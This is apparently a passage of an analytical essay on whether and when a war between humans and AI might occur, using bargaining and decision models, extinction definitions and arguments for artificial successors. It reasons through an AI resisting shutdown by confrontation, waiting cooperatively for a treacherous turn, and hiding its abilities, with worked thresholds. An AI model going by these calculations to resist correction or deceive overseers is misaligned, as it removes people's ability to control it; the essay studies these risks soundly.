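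Once an AI side is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, everything it leaves to them reduces its own output. It will keep them as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni uses α (alpha) for the weight the AI side gives to human welfare and 1 − α for the weight it gives to its own goal. If resources produce κ units of whatever the AI side wants, and humans' pre-AI welfare is b, α must exceed κx_h/(κx_h + b). With x_h = 0.25 and b = 0.63, that is about 0.80 if κ is 10 and about 0.98 if κ is 100. These figures depend on the units used to measure the two kinds of benefit, but in general, more capable AI may have to care more about humans because it gives up more by sparing resources for them.

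Mohseni proves these results within the model but assumes how the model's quantities will change as AI becomes more capable. The assumptions are that AI will become more independent and gain bargaining power, that humans will lose more in a conflict, and that the damage humans can do will shrink relative to the AI side's output. The claim that AI would eventually need almost perfect alignment also depends on the assumption that its goals are insatiable, so that more capable systems always find more valuable uses for resources.

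These assumptions are plausible, but none is certain. If robots lagged far behind software, AI could become much more intelligent while θ hardly changed. People might keep finding new work that AI needs. The share that humans require could also fall. If AI made humans' resources ten times as productive, x_h would be 0.1, and an AI side with θ = 0.8 could still gain from a deal that left humans better off than before.

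### Whether defeat would mean extinction

Humans could lose a war completely and still survive as a species. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of RAND, describes a study of whether AI could kill everyone. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis, which was that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

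The team studied whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as success if anyone survived. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

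Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move to places that were still habitable. The team considered engineered diseases and far more powerful greenhouse gases plausible extinction threats, though using either to cause extinction would be immensely difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

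According to Vermeer's team, an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help it while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep functioning without human support. It would need to function on its own because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that an AI that didn't meet all four conditions would fail, but that someone could plausibly create one that did, perhaps unintentionally.

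The need to function without humans is closely related to θ in Mohseni's model. An AI side with θ = 0.7 would lose 30 percent of its output if it killed everyone. If θ were close to zero, killing everyone would in effect destroy the AI side too. So an AI that won a war while it still needed people would have a strong reason to keep many of them alive and working, especially those who could repair power lines, as conquerors have often done with farmers. Humanity would survive, though possibly in misery.

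An intent to cause extinction may be less necessary than Vermeer suggests. Soares said on Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence could kill people without malice, as a side effect of collecting more sunlight and running more computers. Vermeer's team concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios were deliberate attacks using familiar kinds of threat, not cases where an AI changed the whole planet for its own purposes.

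*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* disputes the study for another reason. It argues that once an AI had control over humanity, it could kill everyone much more easily and could take billions of years to do it. This is a strong argument that an AI could cause extinction, because people in a remote place might survive a plague but would have little chance against an unopposed enemy that could keep looking for them indefinitely. It does not show that the AI would want to kill everyone, and an AI that no longer feared humans would have one less reason to do so.

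### Whether an independent AI would leave people alone

In 2024 Matthew Barnett argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. As Mohseni presents this argument, people who care only about consumption could be satisfied with few resources, so an AI with a limited goal would gain little by hurting them. Mohseni agrees, reasoning that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails.

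But the AI might want the same land and energy as humans. The economics writer Noah Smith, who is otherwise hopeful about human jobs, accepts much the same exception as Salib and Goldstein: if energy can be turned into computing, it might be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. An AI side that could outbid people for farmland, electricity and materials might leave them too poor to survive, without any fighting.

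*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares what could happen to humans with what happened to horses. After cars arrived, the number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. Those that remained were useful for some jobs or had owners who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could find more efficient uses for our matter and energy, and that it is unlikely to care about us. The comparison shows that a population can collapse without a war. But people controlled how many horses were born, and horses owned nothing, whereas humans would start with most of the world's property and would presumably try to defend it.

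The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that a law accepted by everyone could protect people's property and let them live on the income from it. Mohseni replies that someone would still have to enforce the law. If humans no longer had any leverage, the enforcer would have to be an AI that cared about them, or AI systems would need some built-in constraint, and either would require solving the alignment problem.

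Economic growth would reduce the share of resources people need, but it would not necessarily make them safer. In the model, a fully independent AI that does not care about humans will leave them enough only if the share they need, x_h, is smaller than γ, the damage they can do as a fraction of the AI side's output. Better technology lowers both, and if they fall at the same rate, their ratio stays the same. Since people will always need some land, food and energy, x_h may eventually stop falling while γ continues to shrink.

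Barnett's argument is therefore convincing for an AI with limited goals, but much less so for one that can always use more resources. Even an AI with limited goals would not necessarily leave people with everything they value. Mohseni points out that humans may want to be able to correct an AI, and that the AI could have a reason to resist. It might feed and house everyone but prevent them from ever regaining control, which would be a form of disempowerment.

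If many AI systems exist, those that keep more resources may spread faster. Suppose that well-behaved systems leave a quarter of their resources to humans and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 40 percent of their resources, selfish systems lose 20 percent on average, which is less than the well-behaved ones give up, so they still spread faster. If the monitors take 60 percent, the average loss is 30 percent, and the selfish systems die out. The outlook for humans is worse if the monitors are themselves AI systems that may turn selfish. Even if most AI systems have no reason to harm people, as Barnett expects, the few with unlimited goals could still end up with most of the land and energy.

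## Whether the conflict would come before a singularity

An AI side that grows stronger every year has a reason to delay a war, while the humans facing it have a reason to fight sooner. Whether a war would come before superintelligence therefore depends on which side starts it and how long that side can wait.

### Why humans might act first

The bargaining model described earlier has only one round, so a deal settles everything. Goldstein adds a second round to show what happens when one side is gaining strength. Humans and AI first choose between fighting and making a deal. If they fight, the winner also takes whatever there is to divide in the second round. If they make a deal, they face the same choice in the second round, when AI may be stronger. This possible shift in power gives humans a reason to start a preventive war.

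Goldstein gives no figures for the two rounds, but a simple example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose each round's resources are worth 1, and a war now would destroy a fraction d of them in both rounds. Humans have a probability p₁ of winning a war now and p₂ of winning one later.

- Fighting now is worth 2p₁(1 − d) to humans on average.
- If they keep the peace, the AI side can offer them at most everything in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round it has to offer them only what they could get by fighting then, which is p₂(1 − d).
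- Humans therefore prefer war now if 2p₁(1 − d) is greater than 1 + p₂(1 − d). This is the same as saying that 2p₁ − p₂ is greater than 1/(1 − d).

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the threshold 1/(1 − d) is 1.25. When the humans' chance of winning is about to fall from 80 percent to 10 percent, 2p₁ − p₂ is 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the humans fight. When it is about to fall only to 50 percent, 2p₁ − p₂ is 1.1, which is below the threshold, so the two sides can make a deal.

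In the first case, both sides would do better under a peaceful deal than in a war. War is worth 1.28 to humans and 0.32 to the AI side. If the AI side instead gave humans all of the resources now and half of them later, humans would get 1.5 and the AI side 0.5. But once humans had only a 10 percent chance of winning a war, the AI side could keep the peace by giving them 0.08. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe a promise of half.

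Humans also need a good chance of winning now. With these losses, even people who expected to have no chance later would fight only if they put their present chance above 62.5 percent. If war would destroy half of the resources, they would not fight however far they expected their chances to fall. But these limits hold only if the two rounds matter equally. If the later period were nine times as long as the first, humans with an even chance now and a 10 percent chance later would get 4 by fighting and at most 1.72 by waiting. People who care about the distant future therefore have more reason to fight early than the two-round example suggests.

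Some past conflicts fit this pattern. Goldstein mentions the view that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from overtaking it. He also mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which is more encouraging because it was a single air raid. He draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that the motive for preventive war is much weaker if the rising side is unlikely to overtake the other. Humans could not count on this with AI, which has no obvious ceiling. A rising side may also have less reason to demand new terms later if it is content with its position, perhaps because it benefits from trade.

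At present, preventive action against AI would resemble the air raid more than the First World War, and would usually be much milder than either. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, making it the second of the leading AI laboratories to reveal such a pause. Nobody would call this a war, because the models could not resist.

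By the arithmetic above, people who are nearly certain to win at almost no cost should act as soon as they expect to become any weaker. They mostly don't, because the example leaves out everything they would give up by stopping, including the benefits of AI and their lead over competitors. Many of them may also doubt that AI will ever be a rival. But if they wait until the danger is obvious, AI may be strong enough to fight back. A preventive war between humans and AI would have to start in that interval, while AI could resist but humans still expected to win. (De Garis's Terrans follow similar reasoning, but they attack the people building the machines.)

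### Why sudden jumps are more dangerous

Goldstein expects AI's chances of winning to improve for three reasons. First, models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, which gives companies a reason to keep buying both. Second, he points to "emergent capabilities", abilities that larger models gain suddenly after smaller ones have shown almost no sign of them. Third, AI that helps to improve AI could accelerate progress.

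The last two could produce sudden changes, which are worse than gradual ones even if AI ends up equally strong. For example, suppose there are three rounds, war destroys a fifth of the resources in every remaining round, and the humans' chance of winning falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, either all at once or in two equal steps.

| | Chance in round 1 | Chance in round 2 | Chance in round 3 | Value to humans of fighting in round 1 | Most they can get by keeping the peace in round 1 |
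|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | 60% | 10% | 10% | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Steady fall | 60% | 35% | 10% | 1.44 | 1.56 |

If humans' bargaining power falls steadily, they are still strong enough in the second round to insist on a reasonable share, so they lose less by waiting. A sudden fall removes nearly all of that power before they can use it. Goldstein reports Fearon's argument that rational rivals may be able to prevent war by bargaining when power shifts continuously. Levy's historical examples of dangerous jumps include the completion of Russia's trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the sale of Czech weapons to Egypt in 1955. A fast change also gives leaders less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement, and they may treat it as a sign that their rival will end up far ahead.

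AI's military strength might not jump in this way. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a sudden improvement even if the underlying skill has grown steadily. A new ability to break into computers might have an effect at once, but one that required factories would take time.

A steady power shift could also leave humans with very little without ever giving them a good enough reason to start a war. In the three-round example, they would accept 88 percent of the resources in the first round, 48 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third.

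Some deals themselves shift power between the two sides. Goldstein compares them to a dispute over high ground, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever gets the land becomes stronger and can then demand more. (He names Lebanon as Israel's opponent there, but it was Syria.) Suppose an AI system accepts an off-switch in return for a guaranteed supply of computing power. Once the switch works, humans can threaten to use it unless the system accepts less computing power. If humans instead let the system improve itself in return for a promise to leave them alone, it may soon be strong enough to break the promise.

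Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would produce a limited power shift. This seems too pessimistic. If rivals can accept gradual changes, as Fearon's argument suggests, they might agree to a small amount of self-improvement followed by new inspections and bargaining. Humans would still need a way to stop the process if they objected to what they found, and the AI side would have to believe that humans wouldn't stop it without a good reason.

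### Why an AI might fight before it was ready

An AI that expects to grow stronger will usually do better by waiting, but people might shut it down first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Denis Saklakov, January 2026) calculates when such an AI would gain by seizing control. In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 for each time step it runs. In each step, humans shut it down with probability p, after which it earns nothing. It can instead "confront" them, losing C in reward, and then run forever with no risk of shutdown. The discount factor γ measures the AI's patience, with a reward in the next step worth γ times as much as the same reward now.

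- Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).
- Confronting humans at once is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI gives up its reward for the current step and pays the cost, but it collects every reward after that.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50.3 steps of reward to the AI and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward lost through confrontation. The AI therefore does better by confronting humans if C is less than about 48.7. A less patient AI has less to gain. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown per step, it does better by confronting humans only if C is less than about 3.7.

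Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which removes the main reason for a weak AI to hold back. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown, and fighting had no other downside, the AI would compare the value of cooperating, 50.3, with the value of winning, 99, multiplied by its chance of success. It would then need about a 51 percent chance of success to attack. If the risk of shutdown were 10 percent per step, cooperating would be worth only about 9.2, and a chance of about 9 percent would be enough. An AI that knew people would replace it after the current step would attack if its chance of success were just over 1 percent.

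If an attempt also takes away 20 steps of reward, whether or not it succeeds, these thresholds rise to about 71 percent for a shutdown risk of 1 percent and about 29 percent for a risk of 10 percent. An AI with little time left still has little to lose by fighting. Companies routinely replace their models, so this is a concern if those models ever develop long-term goals.

Whether an AI would treat replacement as a loss depends on its goals. If it expects its successor to pursue the same goal, it has no reason to risk a conflict to avoid being replaced. Retraining that changed its goal could be as bad for it as being switched off. An AI whose only goal is its current task has nothing to protect in the distant future. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the break-ins of 2026. Saklakov models an aligned AI as one that counts attacking humans as extremely bad in itself, so it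 cooperates however likely they are to shut it down.

A desperate attack, such as one with a 9 percent chance of success, would also usually fail. It could kill people, but the most likely result is a short conflict that humans win, followed by much stricter control of other AI systems. The AI most likely to fight early is therefore the least likely to fight a long and even war.

### Why an AI might wait

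In Saklakov's model, the AI attacks at once or never because it gains nothing by waiting. He notes that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI became more capable over time. As a further illustration, suppose the AI has a 60 percent chance of success now and would have a 90 percent chance after 50 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 as before, and fighting itself doesn't reduce the AI's payoff. If the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step, attacking now is worth about 59 and waiting is worth about 64, so the AI waits. If the risk is 10 percent per step, waiting is worth only about 9 because humans would almost certainly shut the AI down first, so it attacks now.

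An AI could also reduce the risk of shutdown by behaving well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a misaligned AI that cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to win and turns against people. If the AI seemed friendly and useful, nobody would see a power shift coming, so humans would have no reason to start a preventive war. They might even give it more computers and more control over machinery.

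Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that cooperation would also save such an AI the resources it would otherwise spend on hiding and fighting. They think it could work with its owners until it was a full superintelligence with a large infrastructure, and only then betray them.

Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an AI is safe, but it isn't evidence that it is plotting either, since a friendly system would behave well too. Concealment is also hard to interpret. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any highly capable AI they discovered, and hiding is easy enough, even an aligned AI may hide its abilities because it values continuing to run.

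Waiting would be risky for a treacherous AI even if it behaved cooperatively. Its developers might change its goals during ordinary training or replace it with a better model before it was strong enough to stop them. A rival company might also build an AI with different goals.

Turchin and Denkenberger thought this last danger could make an AI act hastily. They supposed that about 100 teams would build AGI within two years of one another. If the teams succeeded at even intervals, the second would succeed about seven days after the first. An AI with a week's lead might try to stop its rivals by causing a global catastrophe, since it would have no time to find a subtler method.

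Those figures do not fit the industry of 2026, in which a few companies build the most advanced models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei puts the leading American companies within a few months of each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An AI with a few months' lead would still be in a hurry, though less so than one with a week's lead. If several companies' models reached a dangerous level together, none of the models could safely assume that it would be the one to benefit from waiting.

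### When AI acts in published scenarios

Turchin and Denkenberger divide the development of AI into three stages and look for the catastrophes that could happen at each. The table gives examples from their classification.

| Stage | What AI is like | How it might cause a catastrophe | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Excellent at some tasks, but unable to improve itself | A computer virus with some AI abilities takes over weapons or infrastructure | Before a singularity |
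| Young AI | Slightly above human level and improving itself | It provokes a nuclear war or releases a simple biological weapon to protect itself or stop its rivals | During it |
| Mature AI | In control of the Earth | It builds something in space that harms the Earth, and wipes people out if they try to interfere | After it |

They estimate that the danger will be greatest after the first self-improving AI appears and before one AI or a group of AIs gains global power. A young AI may have escaped from its developers, who could search for it, shut down the internet or use a copy of it to hunt for the original. It would need to protect itself quickly and would not yet be able to do so elegantly. A more advanced AI with technology such as microscopic machines might be able to take over without killing anyone. On this view, a moderately capable AI could be more violent than a superintelligence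 because it would have fewer options.

This is a good argument that weakness can make an AI more dangerous. But a young AI would probably depend on people to keep its data centres running, so a nuclear war could destroy it along with humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that it might need some people alive, and imagine it enslaving them with a virus that infects the brain. A less ambitious AI would have a strong reason to avoid such a war.

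Their dates are also out of date. They relied on a 2017 survey that they say gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. The AI agents of 2026 are ahead of that timetable. They do not fit neatly into any one stage, because they already help build their successors but people can still switch them off.

*AI 2027*, a story that Eli Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings. In one, a company carries on after finding evidence that its AI is misaligned. A later, superintelligent system gains people's trust and oversees the construction of a robot economy, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. This is a treacherous turn after a singularity. In the other ending, the company avoids a war by slowing down and replacing the misaligned system while it still can.

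Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, starts its pandemic before it makes itself superintelligent. It therefore takes a much greater risk than the AI in *AI 2027*, which can wait until it no longer needs human workers. But Sable acts in secret, and people who do not know they have an enemy cannot retaliate. Its attack comes before a singularity, but most people would not recognise it as a war.

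These are stories, and their writers chose when the AI would attack, so they are not evidence about which timing is more likely. They suggest that an AI with a free choice would avoid an open war, either by attacking secretly or by waiting until resistance was hopeless. A long war is more likely if that plan goes wrong, for example if humans discover it too early for the AI to win easily but too late to shut the AI down.

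### Proposals to slow the power shift

Goldstein proposes limits on capability growth, including restrictions on using AI systems to improve other AI systems. Such limits would give people more time to understand each new model and strengthen their defences. They could also turn a sudden power shift into a series of smaller ones, leaving more room for a deal.

The heads of two leading AI companies made related proposals on 30 November 2026, though these addressed the risks of AI in general, not war specifically. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the development of the most advanced models.

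The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to build better ones. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The difference grows with each generation of models. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days after each would add 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

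Neither waiting period would make any single jump in ability smaller. How useful a wait is depends on whether people spend it finding out what the new model can do, and whether they are willing to abandon the model if they don't like what they find. Two weeks is hardly enough for that, given that METR can no longer reliably measure the best systems. Häggström compares the slowdown Amodei is offering to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

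Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in such a close race and said that no incident had prompted it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. The move could help even if AI progressed at the same speed, because a power shift depends on how quickly humans fall behind.

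OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, comes closer to limiting the power shift itself. It proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. If this worked, AI could not make a large jump without human approval. But Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they say the limits should evolve. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

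That is a little unfair, since a limit that moves can still keep companies from advancing too quickly. The larger problem is that the limit might be set on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier. A model's chance of winning a war would also depend on how many copies were running and what machinery they controlled. Connecting the same model to a million robots might change the balance of power without changing the model's perplexity.

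Both plans also depend on competitors. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. A lead of 6 to 12 months would be too short if Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, and there may be no way to get more time if Amodei is right that a pause is infeasible.

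A slowdown that began too late could even encourage an early attack. In the earlier illustration, an AI with a 60 percent chance of success preferred to wait 50 steps for a 90 percent chance. If a slowdown made it wait 100 steps, waiting would be worth about 55 and attacking now about 59, so it would do better to attack now. An AI with a 20 percent chance, facing the same 1 percent risk of shutdown, would not attack now with or without the slowdown. This is a reason to slow down while AI is still weak, which is also when Mohseni thinks a binding agreement with it is most likely to work.

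Turchin and Denkenberger think delaying superintelligence carries another risk, which is that viruses with limited AI abilities would become more dangerous because people would have filled the world with hackable machines by the time it arrived. This is a reason to secure the machines, but it gives only weak support for building superintelligence sooner.

### Before, during, after or never

A war before a singularity is most likely if AI gains physical power faster than it learns to improve itself. Companies might deploy millions of robots and hand over power grids to AI while research still depended on people. For years, AI could then be capable of serious damage without being overwhelmingly strong. One side would also need a reason to fight early rather than wait. For example, humans might discover that widely used systems were hiding hostile goals, or those systems might learn that people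 were about to replace them. If AI lacked that physical power, an early attack would probably be brief, and people would respond as they did to the break-ins of 2026, by pausing and investigating.

The strongest reasons to attack would come during a singularity, when humans could see their chances of winning falling quickly and an AI might still be vulnerable to shutdown or a rival. But a singularity that lasted only days would probably be over before any government decided what to do.

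If a misaligned AI managed to wait until after a singularity to attack, the conflict would probably be too one-sided to be much of a war. An evenly matched war would then be more likely between superintelligent systems. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that open fighting between such systems could be as dangerous to bystanders as a nuclear war is to neutral countries, even if neither side was trying to kill people. One side might also threaten humans to blackmail another that cared about them.

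There might also never be a war. AI could turn out to be what Good called "docile", or it could have limited goals and gain more from trade than from fighting. Developers might detect and correct hostile systems while those systems were still easy to switch off. But peace could also last because humans never had a good enough reason to fight, even as they accepted a smaller share in each round.

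## Who counts as humanity

If an AI side won a war and killed every member of *Homo sapiens*, humanity would still have survived on some definitions that philosophers use. Nick Bostrom, for example, defines "humanity" as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI that came from Earth and could win such a war would seem to qualify.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) combines Bostrom's definition of humanity with a minimal definition of extinction, under which humanity is extinct if examples of it once existed and none exist at some later time. A single surviving machine is then enough to prevent "human extinction". Torres does not think this makes killing biological humans any better. Two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction while wanting to protect different things.

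Whose survival matters is a moral question, so we cannot answer it by counting who is still alive after a war.

### Four ways to define humanity

The narrowest definition of humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*. IPBES's *extinction*, a glossary entry from an intergovernmental biodiversity body, defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. By this test, humanity ends when the last person dies, even if machines remain.

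A wider definition adds the species' biological descendants. People might edit their genes until their descendants could no longer have children with unmodified humans. Under the narrow definition, humanity would end with the last unmodified person, even if that person died of old age and left healthy modified descendants. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value, and he thinks such a change might be very desirable. The wider definition does not count this change as extinction, but it still excludes all machines.

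Others define humanity by continuity of mind or culture. An upload is a mind copied from a brain into a computer, and Bostrom says a successful one would keep the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. On this view, an upload could still be human, and so could people who had merged with their technology, as Kurzweil expects everyone to do. The philosopher Johann Frick shows why culture might matter too by imagining generations of humans who each start from nothing, without knowing that anyone lived before them. Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost even though the species survived. It is hard to decide how much continuity is enough. Today's language models learned from far more human writing than anyone could read, so under a loose standard they might already count as human.

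The broadest definitions include any successor that carries on what we value. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants with "at least comparable moral status" to ours, even if they are not biological. Toby Ord, another philosopher, values humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would extend "humanity" to any new moral agents we give rise to. Bostrom's definition, as worded, requires only intelligence and an origin on Earth, so a machine that killed everyone to make more paperclips could meet it without meeting Ord's.

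In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and rejects both the narrowest and the broadest definitions. She imagines three disasters that the species survives, and thinks humanity has ended in each. The first leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship. Her definition also excludes uploads and AI, however well they live.

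Her definition explains why few people would be content if only a handful of humans survived. But it makes the factual question of whether humanity survived depend on the moral question of whether it flourished. If a dictatorship made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, humanity would, by her definition, have gone extinct and come back, although people were alive the whole time. It seems clearer to say that humanity survived and suffered terribly. Flourishing could be the reason survival is worth wanting without being part of the definition of survival.

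### Torres's types of extinction

"Extinction" also has several meanings. Torres's book *Human Extinction* distinguishes at least six types, and *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) applies three of them to AI: terminal, final and normative extinction.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | The population of *Homo sapiens* falls to zero, whether or not it stays there | An AI kills everyone, then grows new people from stored cells a century later |
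| Phyletic | *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species | Natural selection gradually changes the whole population over a million years |
| Terminal | *Homo sapiens* dies out, and this remains the case forever | People create a genetically modified species, and the last unmodified humans later die out |
| Final | Terminal extinction happens, and we have no successors | A plague kills everyone before anyone has built an AI that can survive alone |
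| Normative | We have successors, but they lack something that one thinks they ought to have | Intelligent machines without consciousness replace us |
| Premature | Humanity dies out too soon, before it has achieved something important | Everyone dies before scientists have completed a theory of the universe |

Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, even an AI that murdered everyone. Such an AI would cause terminal extinction without final extinction, which Torres calls "a technological case of parricide". If it then did nothing but make paperclips, it would also cause normative extinction. An AI victory could cause final extinction only if the AI failed to outlast us, for example because it started a nuclear war while it still needed people to run its power stations.

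Facts alone cannot establish that normative extinction has happened. Two observers could agree about everything the machines did and felt, yet disagree about whether the machines had what a successor ought to have. The other types also involve choices about how to define words, but they don't require deciding which lives are worthwhile.

Torres uses these distinctions to criticize some signatories of a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Torres argues that some notable signatories are not mainly worried about our species. They belong to movements such as transhumanism, which hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.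 Torres says that people in these movements want to avoid final and normative extinction but would accept or even welcome terminal extinction once worthy successors existed.

The definitions by Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill show that Torres is right about the ambiguity, but the accusation is too sweeping. EA Forum's *Human extinction*, a wiki entry from a community Torres accuses, defines the term as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. People can also use a broad definition to cover our descendants without being indifferent to the death of everyone now alive.

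In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres acknowledges that many of these thinkers never call for human extinction. Torres calls their position "extinction neutralism", meaning that they don't much care whether humanity survives alongside its successors. Torres argues that this would have almost the same result as favouring extinction, because the successors would have better uses for the resources that keep us alive. That is plausible if the successors always want more resources. But if they have limited goals or care about people, humanity could survive even if today's philosophers are indifferent to whether it does.

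### The argument for artificial heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec made an early and cheerful case for machines replacing humanity. He expected self-improving machines to dominate a "postbiological world" in which humanity had lost its place to "its own artificial progeny". He saw this as a kind of parenthood, in which the machines would inherit our culture without our genes and we could be proud of them as our descendants.

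Later writers have added to the case. Put together, it has five premises:

1. What matters about humanity is what humans can do and experience, such as reasoning, making art and being happy. Membership of a particular species does not matter in itself.
2. Machines could do and experience these things, perhaps better than we can.
3. Machines that we made, and that learned from our culture, would be our descendants in every way that matters.
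4. Resources are limited, so keeping humans alive would leave less for artificial beings with better lives.
5. If we could make the world much better for future generations without giving up much ourselves, morality gives us a strong reason to do so.

The first three premises support the conclusion that a future without humans could be good. The last two are needed for the much stronger claim that we should bring such a future about. The philosopher Derek Shiller makes this stronger claim in *In Defence of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for artificial creatures.

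Suppose the resources that support one person could support ten artificial beings, each with a life twice as good. If only total welfare counts, replacing the person turns 1 unit of welfare into 20. But by the same reasoning, those ten beings should give way to anything that could produce more welfare from the same resources, and no successor would ever be entitled to keep its place. Shiller could accept that, but it makes the argument seem less like a case for parents providing for their children and more like a case for a factory replacing its equipment.

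Shiller's argument also gives an AI little justification for war. It assumes that we will be able to give artificial creatures whatever traits we choose, but nobody chose the goals of a misaligned AI. It further requires that the sacrifice be small, and the violent deaths of eight billion people would not be a small sacrifice.

The economist Robin Hanson defends the premise about descent in a 2023 essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He argues that our distant descendants will have values very different from ours whether they are biological or artificial. If we can accept this in our great-great-grandchildren, he thinks it is mere partiality to dread it in machines that will also grow out of our society. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human values would stay the same without AI, but it doesn't excuse a violent takeover. Children normally take their parents' place because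 their parents grow old, and the fact that values always change wouldn't justify a child in murdering them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argues that succession is inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons:

- No government or organisation controls the world on behalf of all humanity.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
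- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power would pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, and he encouraged people to think positively about it. His last reason is the weakest, because even a very intelligent AI might still depend on human repair crews. Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good, any more than the certainty of death makes death good. *Call for Abstracts* (Torres, 2025) defines pro-extinctionism in Silicon Valley as the view that AGI or some other "posthuman" *ought* to replace our species, so someone who only predicts the replacement does not hold that view.

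Some people in the industry want a successor to humanity. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* describes a 2025 symposium in San Francisco on the "worthy successor", held by Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher. Faggella defines this as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" it to humanity as the ruler of the world. He says that AI founders and researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said that many AI researchers in Palo Alto think it would be good to wipe people out. Both accounts are weak evidence of how common such views are, because Faggella was describing his own event and Lanier was giving his impression of his colleagues.

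### Consciousness and values

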